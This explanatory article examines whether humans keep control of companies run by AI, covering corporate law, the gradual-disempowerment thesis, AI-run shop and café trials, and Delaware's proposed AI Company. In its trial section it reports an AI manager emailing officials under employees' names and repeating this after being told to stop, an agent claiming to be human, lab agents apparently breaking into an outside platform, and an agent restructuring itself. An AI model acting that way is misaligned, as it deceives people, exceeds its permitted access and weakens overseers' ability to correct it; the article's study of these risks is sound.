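# Do humans keep control of companies and other economic institutions once AI does all the work?

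## What does it mean for humans to control a company staffed by AI?

A fully automated firm is a company in which AI systems do all the work that employees and managers used to do. Humans may still own its shares, sit on its board and serve as chief executive, and company law gives those people the right to direct the business. Lawyers, economists and AI safety researchers disagree about how much control that right would give them in practice once all their subordinates are AI systems. The question also matters to people outside these companies, because companies make, transport and sell most of what people in a modern economy live on.

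### Who may give orders in a company

A company is a legal person. It owns property, signs contracts and borrows money in its own name, and it continues to exist when the people involved change. Means (1931), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, gave the example of Henry Ford. He and his family held every share in the Ford Motor Company, but the corporation legally owned the factories. Watson (2021), in *Viewing Artificial Persons in the AI Age Through the Lens of History*, traces the idea through English law to *Salomon v A Salomon & Co Ltd*, an 1897 case in which the House of Lords held that a company is a separate person from its shareholders, even if the same people run the business and take the profits as before incorporation.

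Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, an individual, a partnership or another corporation can create such a person by doing little more than filing a certificate with the state. *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a practice note for lawyers, concentrates on Delaware because it is a leading place to incorporate. Delaware's rules also illustrate the usual chain of authority well.

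Shareholders are at the top of that chain, but they do not run the business. They elect directors, and Delaware law normally lets the holders of a majority of the voting shares remove any director, or the whole board, without giving a reason. If a company staggers its directors' terms, shareholders usually need to show cause. The board manages the company or directs those who do. It typically appoints the chief executive, who hires and instructs everyone else. According to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, some major transactions also need the shareholders' consent, and directors owe the company and its shareholders duties of loyalty and care.

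A board gives orders through a chain of command and gets its information through the same chain. Directors aren't expected to observe the company's work themselves, and the statute fully protects them when they rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees or carefully chosen experts.

Economists describe each link as a relation between a principal and an agent who does work for the principal. The agent may know more than the principal or want something else. In "AI agent", the word instead means a software system that carries out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step, though such a system can also be an agent in the economists' sense. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole built a model that distinguishes formal authority, the recognised right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. Real authority often lies with whoever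 has the information.

### Owners without control

Shareholders of large companies lost much of their real authority long before AI. Adolf Berle, a lawyer, and Gardiner Means, an economist, made this case famous in a 1932 book, and much of the evidence is in an article Means published the year before. Means distinguished three things people often confuse: owning an enterprise (having an interest in it), controlling it (having power over it) and managing it (acting for it). For example, a child who inherits a business owns it, while the child's guardian controls it. Means argued that, for practical purposes, control lies with whoever can actually choose a majority of the directors.

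He then sorted the 200 largest American railroads, utilities and industrial companies at the end of 1929. Management controlled 44 per cent of them, and those companies held 58 per cent of the combined wealth of all 200. One person or a compact group owned half or more of the stock in only 11 per cent.

The largest shareholder of the Pennsylvania Railroad held 0.34 per cent of its stock, and the twenty largest together held 2.7 per cent. A shareholder with such a small stake could skip the annual election, cast a vote that counted for almost nothing, or sign the vote over to a committee that the existing management had picked. So management in effect chose its own successors, even though shareholders still had the right to elect the board.

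That right could still be effective if someone paid to use it. In 1929 John D. Rockefeller Jr., with 14.5 per cent of the voting stock of Standard Oil of Indiana, wanted to remove its chairman. The chairman refused to resign or to let Rockefeller use the company's system for collecting votes. Rockefeller canvassed the shareholders at considerable expense and won with 59 per cent of all the votes outstanding. Means wondered whether a man with less money and prestige could have done it.

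The figures are rough. Means had reasonably reliable information on nearly two-thirds of the companies and admitted that many of his percentages were based on careful guesses, and historians have since disputed how uniform the pattern was. The precedent still shows that a formal right can remain intact while its holders lose real authority, though in 1929 that authority went to other people rather than to AI.

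Watson, a law professor at the University of Auckland, puts the separation much earlier. The English East India Company's charter of 1657 made its capital permanent. After that, directors controlled the capital and shareholders could no longer overrule them. In her view, companies have been close to autonomous systems ever since, so she calls replacing an already constrained human board with AI "an incremental change". But her history is mostly about the separation between investors and the board, and both were made up of people. Even in an example she borrows from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, in which a disaster kills every employee of the carmaker Peugeot, the company survives by borrowing money and hiring other people.

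### Four stages of automation

AI could take over the chain from the bottom up.

| Stage | What AI systems do | Humans who remain |
|---|---|---|
| AI as workers | The tasks of ordinary staff | Shareholders, directors, chief executive, managers |
| AI as managers | Also the planning, supervising and reporting | Shareholders, directors, chief executive |
| AI as chief executive | Also the running of the company from day to day | Shareholders, directors |
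| AI as board | Also the setting of aims and the oversight | Shareholders |

A company becomes a fully automated firm when AI replaces its managers. Delaware's statute requires every director of an ordinary corporation to be human, so AI cannot replace the board.

Legal scholars have proposed similar sequences of stages, and Watson surveys several of them. Florian Möslein distinguishes AI that assists or augments human directors from autonomous AI that replaces them. John Armour and Horst Eidenmüller expect "self-driving" subsidiaries to come first and whole self-driving corporations later. Martin Petrin foresees a "fused board", a single algorithm that does the work of directors, officers and managers. A company with a fused board might skip some of the stages in the table. Real companies will also be at different stages in different departments, such as the warehouse and the legal department.

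Each stage removes some control points, which are places in an institution where a human can set its aims, approve or stop an action, or replace whoever is acting. The board vote and the chief executive's signature are both control points. A human workforce provides many more that do not appear on an organisation chart, such as the dispatcher who refuses to send out an unsafe truck or the bookkeeper who reports a false invoice.

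A hypothetical logistics company has thousands of human shareholders, none with a large stake. Its board of five human directors has appointed a human chief executive. The workers and managers below her are 10,000 AI agents, which price shipments, choose carriers, plan routes, settle claims and keep the books. Together they make 100,000 recorded decisions a day, ten per agent. Gardiner Means would probably have classed the company as management-controlled, but the label is awkward here because every manager except the chief executive is an AI.

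### A test of control

Whether the six people at the top control this company depends on what control means. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) criticize much of the writing on "loss of control" to AI for never defining it. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, for example, because it happens whatever anyone does. The "entity" sets the goals and uses the "system" to reach them. To be in control, an entity needs four things: the ability to set and reset goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with disturbances, and subsystems whose goals fit those of the whole.

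Suppose the logistics company's board resolves to stop using road carriers with poor safety records, even where they are the cheapest.

The directors can easily set that goal by passing a resolution at one meeting, and they can change or drop it at the next, just as the board of a company with human staff could. But they could lose this ability without noticing. Chin and colleagues point out that when organisations adopt strategic plans written by AI, their stated objectives may drift from what their members value, even if no single decision is clearly wrong. They would keep AI in an advisory role for high-level goals. If the logistics agents draft every option that the directors vote on, the vote is weaker evidence that the directors set the goal.

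The feedback loop is harder, because the directors have to find out whether the agents have really dropped the unsafe carriers, decide what to do about any that remain, act, and then check again. They also need a good enough model of the business to foresee what an order will do. A person who spent one minute on each recorded decision would need about 1,667 hours to review a single day's records, so the directors read summaries written by the agents. They also rely on the agents to act. When the chief executive issues an instruction, software cancels the contracts.

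Chin and colleagues' account of capacity draws on the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, which holds that a system needs a range of responses to match the range of disturbances it will meet. A heater too weak for a blizzard and a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year both fail this requirement. Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do in practice. The logistics board can order every agent to halt, but with no human staff to take over, that would stop every delivery. If the board would never accept that, it has less capacity than its powers suggest.

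The payments company Klarna reported that its AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month and did the work of 700 people. Service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and the chief executive conceded that the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire. Fixing the problem required managers who noticed it and workers who could come back.

Goal alignment requires the parts of an organisation to share its aims in the work they do for it. The paper's example is a delivery company, which needs its drivers to aim at arriving on time but has no reason to care whether a driver also wants to learn the guitar. In the automated company, purchasing agents trained or instructed to minimise cost would work against the safety resolution until someone changed that objective. Tighter rules can improve alignment, but they leave an agent with less discretion to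 handle the unexpected. Chin and colleagues treat this trade-off between capacity and alignment as a standing problem for anyone who works through others.

Directors can control a company without making each decision themselves, just as a shepherd with a dog controls a flock without steering every sheep. Control also varies from goal to goal. The paper expresses this with a function *f*(*g*, *s*) that takes a goal *g* and a system *s* and gives "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system would reliably achieve it. An entity controls a goal *g* if *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes for some system *s* available to it. The same five directors with the same 10,000 agents could therefore control "deliver parcels on time" but not "use only safe carriers".

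In Chin and colleagues' framework, the entity in control can be a person, a company or even an AI system. A fully automated firm might count as being in control because it sets and reaches its goals well, even while its directors and shareholders control nothing. A test of human control therefore has to name the humans as the entity. Meaningful human control then means that people can set an institution's goals, see what it does, change its course in time and count on it to carry out the change.

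The paper is a conceptual preprint that leaves "plausible" and "reliable" to be judged in context. An investigator can use it to decide what to examine, but it sets no threshold for adequate control. For the logistics company, the law determines who may set the goals. An investigator would still have to check whether the summaries are accurate, whether six people can react in time and whether the agents obey, because a company charter can't establish those facts.

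### Two opposed answers

One answer is that legal authority keeps humans in charge. Shareholders can dismiss the board, the board can dismiss the chief executive, and an order from above can switch off any of the agents. Directors of large companies have always delegated work without watching all of it. On this view, AI might even strengthen this chain of authority. Human employees shirk, hide mistakes and pursue their own careers, whereas an intent-aligned AI, one that tries to do what the person or body it works for wants, would carry out the safety resolution as the directors meant it. Some who accept this view worry instead about power concentration, in which a few humans hold most of the control.

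The other answer is that the authority becomes nominal. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states tend to serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people to work, think, pay, fight or comply. The second reason, called implicit alignment, is easy to overlook, the paper suggests, because nobody has yet seen a society without it. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces human participation, without any sudden seizure of power.

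At the logistics company, no human dispatcher, bookkeeper or other employee below the chief executive is left to refuse an order, quit or go to the press, so control rests entirely on oversight by six people. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such close oversight would work, because AI labour is likely to be too fast, extensive and complex for humans to follow. They also expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose ground to companies that hand more control to AI. The directors would keep their seats and votes, but would use them to approve decisions the agents had already made.

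## How much of a business can AI run today, and where do humans step in?

No company the size of the hypothetical logistics firm is known to run without human staff. The closest real cases are a vending machine, a gift shop, a café and three small software businesses, each managed day to day by an AI agent. The AI laboratories are far larger and have automated a good deal of their own research, but people still work at every level. Humans stepped in at all of these places, and a barista caught some of the mistakes.

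### A vending machine with an AI owner

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, put a version of Anthropic's model Claude in charge of a vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office. They called the experiment Project Vend and the agent Claudius. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work. The prompt said that Claudius owned the machine, had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

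Claudius chose the products and prices, managed the stock and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs did the physical work. The business lost money. According to The Decoder, the agent was good at finding suppliers for odd requests, such as Dutch specialty foods, but it sold goods below cost. Anthropic's employees also talked it into steep discounts on tungsten cubes. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) recounts that Claudius at one point claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

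In the second phase, the two companies used newer models, added machines in New York and London, and gave Claudius better tools. According to Anthropic's report, these tools included payment links, which let Claudius collect a customer's money before ordering the goods. Anthropic also put Claudius under an AI chief executive named Seymour Cash, which set targets and approved strategies.

This time the business made a profit, and weeks with negative margins became rare. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half, though The Decoder reports that Cash, the AI chief executive, struggled to assert its authority. It is hard to tell how much Cash contributed, because the models, tools and management all changed between the phases, and a rule like taking payment before ordering helps even without a chief executive.

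A similar machine did much worse at the *Wall Street Journal*. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recalls that reporters there manipulated it into giving away its whole inventory, which bankrupted it. Although the reporters had no formal authority over the machine, they had most of the real authority for a while because the agent believed what they told it.

### A shop and a café

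In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district that sells candles, books, snacks and games. Luna, an AI agent that runs on Claude, manages the shop, which has two human employees. Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000 and a company credit card, but signed the three-year lease itself, at $7,500 a month, or $270,000 in total.

Luna advertised the jobs, interviewed the candidates and hired the staff. It found painters on Yelp, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review. It also ordered too many kinds of scented candle and at first scheduled too few people for the weekend rush. These details come from *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian article on bzh.life that relays Bloomberg's reporting. *On Running a Real Business*, a post that Andon Labs published in Luna's voice 13 days after the opening, described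 growing revenue, deals with local artists and a book club. According to the post, Luna made most decisions without human input and took hard ones to "the Board".

Luna predicted a profit within three months. In KTVU's launch report, *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the founders called that unlikely, and they seem to have been right. Business Today (2026) described the shop as reportedly profitable in late April, but bzh.life, following Bloomberg, put its loss at about $13,000. The bzh.life account is more convincing because it gives an amount and includes Luna's own estimate that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even. Rent alone is roughly half of that. When a reporter from the news site SFGate visited in September, the shop had no customers and was still losing money.

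Luna fired one of the shop's employees in August. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that the employee had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that Luna acted only after being reminded of a policy it had written. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, saw no clear purpose for the shop except to market Andon Labs.

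The dismissal is also weaker evidence of Luna's power than the headlines implied. Andon Labs legally employs everyone in the shop, and its human team handles personnel matters. If Luna cancels a shift, for example, people at the startup sort out the worker's pay. So a dismissal by Luna can take legal effect only if Andon Labs accepts it. Lukas Petersson, one of the company's founders, describes its shops and cafés as having zero human "decision-makers" (Fortune, 2026), but that is too strong for a shop whose legal employer has people handling personnel matters.

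Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm on 18 April 2026 with an AI agent named Mona as its manager. Mona runs on Google's Gemini and works in 30-minute cycles. It found suppliers, set the menu prices, kept the accounts, applied for food permits and hired human baristas to make the coffee.

By early May the café had sold more than $5,700 in food and drink, and less than $5,000 remained of its budget of over $21,000, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). Much of the spending was on setup, so those figures didn't yet show whether the café could cover its running costs. In November, Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026) reported that most days brought fewer than ten purchases. On many days, sales did not exceed the cost of the AI manager's tokens, the units of text by which AI providers charge, so nothing was left for ingredients or wages.

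*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account, according to which Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café even though it had no stove. Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and the staff replied that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf in view of customers, which they called the "Hall of Shame".

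Another incident bears more directly on control. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona emailed alcohol-licensing officials under the names of Andon Labs employees, reasoning that officials would answer a human faster. After a human told it to stop, it emailed officials again under a different colleague's name. The egg mistake came from failing to understand a kitchen, and a better model might not make it. With the emails, a human noticed the problem and stepped in, but that didn't prevent a repeat. Mona may not have been defying the order. Luna needed a reminder of its own policy, and Mona may have lost track of the instruction or read it as covering only the first name.

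### Software companies with an AI chief executive

Shops are an awkward test of full automation because they need people for physical work. Skyfall AI, a startup, chose software instead. In July 2026 it announced that it was looking for a small software business to turn into what it called the first fully autonomous company. BetaKit's *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada* (2026) reported a budget of up to $1 million and a plan to install an AI chief executive. The AI would gradually take over pricing, marketing, customer service, finance and operations, and Skyfall wanted it to double revenue within six months. But Skyfall's technical chief, Kaheer Suleman, said that people should always remain responsible to some extent, according to Dagens PS's *Köper hela företaget*.

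Skyfall had some reason for caution. In late 2025 it had published a business simulator in which players run an amusement park, and humans did several times better than the leading AI agents.

By 9 November Skyfall AI had bought three businesses instead of one and handed them to a network of agents called Steve. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* that the first business's monthly revenue had risen by 127.7 per cent, while the second's was still 3 per cent below its level at purchase. Steve had been running the third for only a week. In its own announcement, Skyfall AI describes the second business more favourably, as having stabilised and begun to win customers after five years of decline, which is compatible with Stanciuc's account.

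The growth figure deserves some suspicion because it comes from the company that built the system and measures revenue, not profit. The announcement also gives no sums of money, so growth from $1,000 a month to $2,277 would be consistent with the claim. Skyfall measured the growth over a quarter but says only that Steve had run the business for "over two months", so some of the increase may have come before Steve took over. There was no similar human-run business for comparison.

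Before Steve acts, a program called a policy engine checks the proposed action's type, cost and effect on customers against a list of rules. It then allows the action, allows it and notifies the owner, holds it for the owner's approval, or blocks it. For instance, an owner might allow refunds of up to $30 and ask to approve larger ones.

Few human companies write down their limits so precisely. But the owner has to think of the right rule in advance. A $30 limit on each refund would not by itself stop a thousand refunds of $29, totaling $29,000. Some of the engine's rules also come from Steve's experience rather than the owner, so an owner who wants to know what the system may do has to keep up with what it has learned.

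Steve can also rewrite parts of itself. During a website update, a growth agent and an engineering agent kept handing the same task back to each other. One of them lacked the access it needed. Steve changed its setup so that a coordinating agent would settle such disputes. Skyfall says such changes must stay within the owner's limits, and this one looks harmless, but the company is now organised differently from the one the owner approved.

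### The AI laboratories

Anthropic and OpenAI, which have far more at stake than a café, have also published figures on how much of their own work they have automated. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Leads" is the fourth level on the company's automation scale and means that Claude does the work under human supervision. Anthropic says none of the work it measured is fully autonomous.

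That is a very fast rise for six months, but Anthropic reported the number itself and used its own models to make the ratings. The figure covers only research and development, so it doesn't measure how much of the company's sales, finance or legal work AI does.

At OpenAI, more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours still needed a human to intervene, according to company measurements that the news site Help Net Security reported in September. The figure leaves out failed tasks, so it doesn't show what share of all tasks agents finish alone.

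The laboratories are somewhere in the first of the four stages of automation. Their supervisors are unusually well qualified, since many could do the research themselves. Executives can still stop a product, as OpenAI's did when they shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. But the company took about a week to discover that its agents had probably broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

### Who could see, who could stop it and who paid

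| Case | Who could see what the AI did | Who could stop it | Who paid for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | Anthropic's staff over Slack, and Andon Labs while restocking | Anthropic and Andon Labs | The organisers |
| Andon Market | Andon Labs, whose founders say they monitor every interaction, and the shop's staff | Andon Labs, as tenant and employer | Andon Labs |
| Stockholm café | Andon Labs and the baristas | Andon Labs, and the baristas for whatever passed through their hands | Andon Labs |
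| Skyfall's businesses | Skyfall, through a record attached to each decision | Skyfall, as owner | Skyfall and its investors |
| AI laboratories | Researchers and managers | Researchers for a task, executives for a product | The laboratories, and outsiders when agents caused harm elsewhere |

In the small trials, the same people, or close partners, watch the AI, can stop it and bear the losses. Andon Labs, for example, watches Luna and can switch it off, and has a motive to step in because it loses money if it doesn't. A large listed company divides these roles: its staff see what is going on, its board can stop things, and its shareholders bear the losses.

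The trials also have many people watching very little business. Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*, a profile by the startup's backer, lists a team of ten, and the café often makes fewer than ten sales a day. The hypothetical logistics company has six people for 100,000 decisions a day. Experts can learn how agents fail from a trial in which they can read every message, but they can't learn from it how many of those failures six people would catch.

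Stopping a trial also causes little disruption. Andon Labs describes its café as a controlled environment for finding failures rather than a commercial venture, and every worker there has a job with Andon Labs whatever Mona does. If the founders closed it, customers in Vasastan would have to buy their coffee elsewhere. The logistics company's board could not halt its agents with so little disruption, and nobody has yet had to make that choice about a real company.

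The baristas knew that the oven would make the eggs explode, though nobody had appointed them to supervise Mona. Larger companies rely on the same kind of knowledge. Amazon tested a system that moved warehouse workers between tasks every three minutes and aimed to save up to 7 million hours of work a year. According to Dagens PS, internal messages show that several warehouse managers asked engineers to switch it off because it ignored differences between workers. Amazon says the complaints came from a few managers early in the test and don't reflect how the system works today. Either way, Amazon heard the complaints because it had managers in the warehouse to make them. None of the shop or café trials removed people like that, though Skyfall's tiny businesses come closer.

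Better models should order fewer unneeded eggs, but that doesn't mean they will be easier to control. They may also make fewer of the obvious mistakes that prompt a supervisor to look more closely, and a competent agent that pursues slightly the wrong goal could produce good monthly figures for a long time. The trials mostly tested whether AI could run a business at all. A money-losing café is a poor place to study whether people could still redirect an AI that ran the business well.

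### Could AI start a company by itself?

Some people expect companies without any human founder or manager. Andon Labs' founders write, "we believe this future is coming regardless", and say they would rather run such businesses first and watch them closely. Their Y Combinator profile calls the safety of having humans in the loop "a mirage".

The trend gives this view some support. Claudius went from losses to profit within a year. Luna and Mona could already do much of the paperwork of opening a business, including hiring and permits, and Luna applied for credit. Software involves little physical work to hold automation back, and very small teams already do well in it. Fathom AI, a sales-software startup in Austin, has three people and 12 AI agents. Records that Fortune (2026) reviewed show an estimated $300,000 in annual recurring revenue within 12 weeks of its launch, on about $300 of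 capital. If three people can do that, removing the last three may not look like a large step. Once one all-AI business worked, its owner could copy the software to start many more.

But AI founded none of these companies. People chose the business, put up the money and decided what counted as success. Earlier "AI CEOs" were tools that advised human executives, who kept the major decisions, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO*. Fathom's three founders picked a narrow market, medical aesthetics, and knew whom to sell to. Choosing a market and knowing its buyers may be the hardest part of the work to hand over, and nobody has shown an AI doing it. The agents in the trials have also been easy to fool. *Wall Street Journal* reporters fooled them for a story, and an all-AI company's customers, suppliers and competitors would have a financial reason to try.

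Human owners also have little reason to step aside. Someone who collects the profits of a software business and spends a few minutes a day approving large refunds would gain almost nothing by giving up the approvals. The evidence therefore suggests that the next step is a small digital company with one human owner and no human employees. Skyfall has set aside $2 million to buy five more startups and run them that way. A company founded by AI would also need its own money and someone to sign contracts for it. Luna, for example, has a credit card and runs a shop, but the lease is in Andon Labs' name.

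## Does the law require a human in charge of a company?

Delaware corporations and British companies must normally have at least one human director. Neither place requires human managers or employees below the board, so the hypothetical logistics company could lawfully replace its chief executive with software too. Some other types of business have looser rules. Legal scholars have argued since 2014 that American law may already allow a company with no people in it, and Delaware is considering a new type of company managed by an AI agent.

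### What the law reserves for people

Section 141 of Delaware's General Corporation Law lets a board delegate management to others. The board needs only one member, but every member must be a natural person, meaning a human being. A corporation also needs officers to sign its formal documents and share certificates, though a director can hold those offices.

Delaware makes an exception for close corporations, which have few shareholders and don't offer their shares to the public. Shareholders can manage a close corporation themselves, without a board, and those shareholders can be other companies.

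In Britain, section 155 of the Companies Act 2006 requires at least one director to be a natural person. A public company needs two directors, but the second can be another company.

Human directors have duties that software can't owe. In the *Caremark* case of 1996, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them the information they need. Directors also breach this duty of oversight if they have such a system but knowingly ignore its warnings. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak, because the board seemed to have had no process of its own for monitoring food safety.

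Shareholders rarely win such cases, because they have to show bad faith and not just a mistake. The logistics company's directors would risk liability if they never asked about unsafe carriers. If they ordered a monthly safety summary from the AI agents and read it, they would probably not be liable, even if the summary was wrong.

The Delaware statute protects directors who rely in good faith on company records or on reports from officers, employees or other persons, but it may not protect directors who rely on reports from an AI agent. A summary written by the agent might count as a company record, but software is not an officer, an employee or a person. The Delaware courts have apparently not ruled on this.

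Replacing officers with AI also leaves shareholders with fewer people to sue. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight. If the logistics company replaced its chief executive with software, only the five directors would still owe that duty.

### What a board can delegate to software

A board can let software do nearly all the daily work, such as setting prices, buying supplies and hiring staff. The resulting contracts would bind the company. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which Delaware and almost every other state have adopted, computer programs can form a contract even if no human knew about or reviewed it.

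Directors must take some decisions themselves. They have to approve a merger agreement, declare it advisable and put it to the shareholders. They also have to propose changes to the company's charter and declare its dividends. But the board can let another "person or body" issue shares if it first sets the maximum number, the period and the lowest price. Since software is not a legal person, a careful board would probably have an officer issue the shares on the software's advice.

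AI can advise on all of these decisions, but the directors must inform themselves before they vote. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held Trans Union's directors liable because they approved the company's sale at a two-hour meeting, relying on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive and without reading the agreement. A board that approved a merger because an AI recommended it, without asking why, would run a similar risk. That risk is smaller today because Delaware has since let companies exempt their directors from paying damages for carelessness.

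For everything else, the courts ask whether the board has abdicated. In *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), a chief executive's contract entitled him to a large payment if the board interfered unreasonably with his management. The Delaware Supreme Court held that a contract isn't an abdication merely because it limits what a board can do later. A board could therefore probably give AI agents very wide powers if it kept the right to overrule them. A resolution requiring the directors always to vote as the software recommended would be much harder to defend. But if the directors followed every recommendation for ten years without being required to, they would still have their formal authority, and a court would have little reason to object.

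### AI systems with seats on a board

Several companies have announced that an AI system has joined their board. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, said it had appointed a program called VITAL to its board. Legally, the program was closer to an observer than a director, but the firm's partners agreed not to make an investment that it did not support. In 2024 International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, made an AI system called Aiden Insight a non-voting observer on its board.

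In October 2025, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced that an AI system called SKAI had become an independent member of its board with a vote. The vote's legal force is doubtful because Kazakhstan's general law on joint-stock companies reserves board seats for natural persons. Even if the vote counts, it is one of several, and the government, as the fund's only shareholder, can change the board.

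VITAL may have had more real authority than SKAI. It had no legal vote, but its human colleagues had promised not to invest against its advice. Requiring human directors doesn't prevent such an arrangement.

### Companies without members

A limited liability company, or LLC, is more flexible than a corporation. Its owners are called members, and they set most of its rules in a contract known as the operating agreement. It doesn't need a board. In 2014 Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, described how someone might use this freedom to create a company that software controls:

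1. A person forms an LLC, becomes its only member and puts money into it.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company must act as a particular piece of software determines.
3. She withdraws from the company, which now has money and instructions but no member.

The software would still not be a legal person. It would control one, though, and could own property and make contracts through it.

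An LLC without members normally has to dissolve. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that many states have adopted, this happens after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern pointed out that the 90-day rule isn't on the model law's list of rules that an operating agreement can't change. On his reading, the founder could write into the agreement that the company will continue without members. Two LLCs might also avoid dissolution by each becoming the only member of the other.

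Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, developed the idea in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) and found it alarming. He argued that states and countries compete for the fees companies pay, so one permissive state or country could supply such companies to the rest of the world. He expected criminals to be among the most interested, because software is cheap to copy and can't be imprisoned. He also thought that governments often don't know who controls a company, so software could run one through a human who signs as instructed.

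Daniel Gervais and John Nay were more optimistic in a 2023 article in *Science*. According to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*, they found that several states' laws don't clearly bar an AI from being in charge of a company. They thought giving AI agents a legal form could make them easier to govern, because anyone an agent harmed would have a company to sue.

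Other lawyers doubt that a court would accept Bayern's result. Matthew Scherer, for example, argued that judges read a statute as a whole and in light of its purpose. The legislators who wrote rules for LLCs were thinking of agreements among members, and they are unlikely to have meant a rule about short gaps in membership to give software control of a legal person. A memberless company would also have practical problems. The state could dissolve it if it didn't file reports and pay fees, and American banks generally have to identify a human who controls a company before opening an account for it.

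No court is known to have upheld a company of this kind. Bayern's reading of the text is plausible, but anyone who put a lot of money into such a company would be relying on a court to accept it. LoPucki's human signatory is the more likely route, because it requires only someone willing to sign and no unusual reading of the statute.

### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

Delaware's proposal would remove some of this uncertainty. On 23 July 2025, the governor signed a resolution directing the state's AI Commission to work with the Secretary of State on a "regulatory sandbox" for AI agents, a supervised trial in which a government relaxes some rules for selected businesses (BillSponsor, *Delaware House Joint Resolution 7*, 2025). By the end of that year, according to the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025), Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez had formed a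 group to look at possible structures.

In July, she and John Nay, who co-wrote the *Science* article, announced the result in Fortune (2026). Nay now runs Norm Ai, a company that encodes law and regulation into AI systems and leads the state's partnership with industry on the project.

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft law dated 2 June, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, with one member and one manager. The manager would have to be an AI agent, which the draft defines as software that pursues "specific, predetermined goals without routine human supervision or intervention". The agent would run the business in the AIC's name, within a written statement of purpose.

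In general the member could be a person or a Delaware company. But only companies could apply to the sandbox, and nobody could form an AIC outside it, so the first members would all be companies.

The member would have to keep the AIC adequately capitalised. The AIC would need enough money to run its business and pay its debts on time. Its assets would have to exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum that the Secretary of State sets, and it would have to hold at least that minimum in cash. The draft leaves the figure blank, but if it were $250,000, an AIC with $1 million of liabilities would need more than $1.25 million in assets, including at least $250,000 in cash.

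The agent would have to document every action in a signed record, and the member would have to keep the records for at least two years after the trial. A court could presume that the agent knew any fact it held or could derive from its training, and that it intended the foreseeable results of its acts. These presumptions would help because many legal claims depend on what somebody knew or intended.

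The draft would let an AIC pursue any lawful purpose except banking, so it would not exclude an AI-run insurance broker, for example. Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) describes the exclusion too broadly, as covering financial services.

During the trial, an AIC could deal only with other organisations, not with individual consumers, so Andon Market, the San Francisco shop that the AI agent Luna manages, could not sell candles to passers-by as an AIC. Before a deal, the AIC would have to give the other side its owner's name and its registration number, explain its liability protection and its end date, and say where to complain. The AIC's name would have to include "AIC" or the full phrase it stands for.

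A committee with ten voting members, including the Attorney General and the Chief Justice, would decide whom to admit. The sandbox would last 30 months, and each test could last at most 24. The act would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it.

### Who could still step in

The Delaware General Assembly draft would leave humans a good many control points.

| Who | Before the AIC starts | While it operates | To end it |
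|---|---|---|---|
| Member | Sets the purpose, chooses the agent, writes the operating agreement, provides the capital | Changes the purpose, agreement or agent; reads any record; takes out profits; starts lawsuits; sells its interest; runs the business if there is no agent | Dissolves the AIC |
| Sandbox committee | Admits or refuses the applicant and sets conditions | Makes rules, requires reports, hears appeals | Suspends or revokes participation |
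| Secretary of State | Reviews the application, sets the minimum capital | Inspects records, issues emergency rules | Orders immediate suspension or dissolution, or applies to the court |
| Other state agencies | Refuse exemptions from the rules they enforce | Enforce those rules | None of their own |
| Attorney General | Votes on the committee | Receives complaints, prosecutes | Applies to the court |
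| Court of Chancery | None | Hears disputes, orders remedies | Dissolves the AIC for cause, appoints someone to wind it up |
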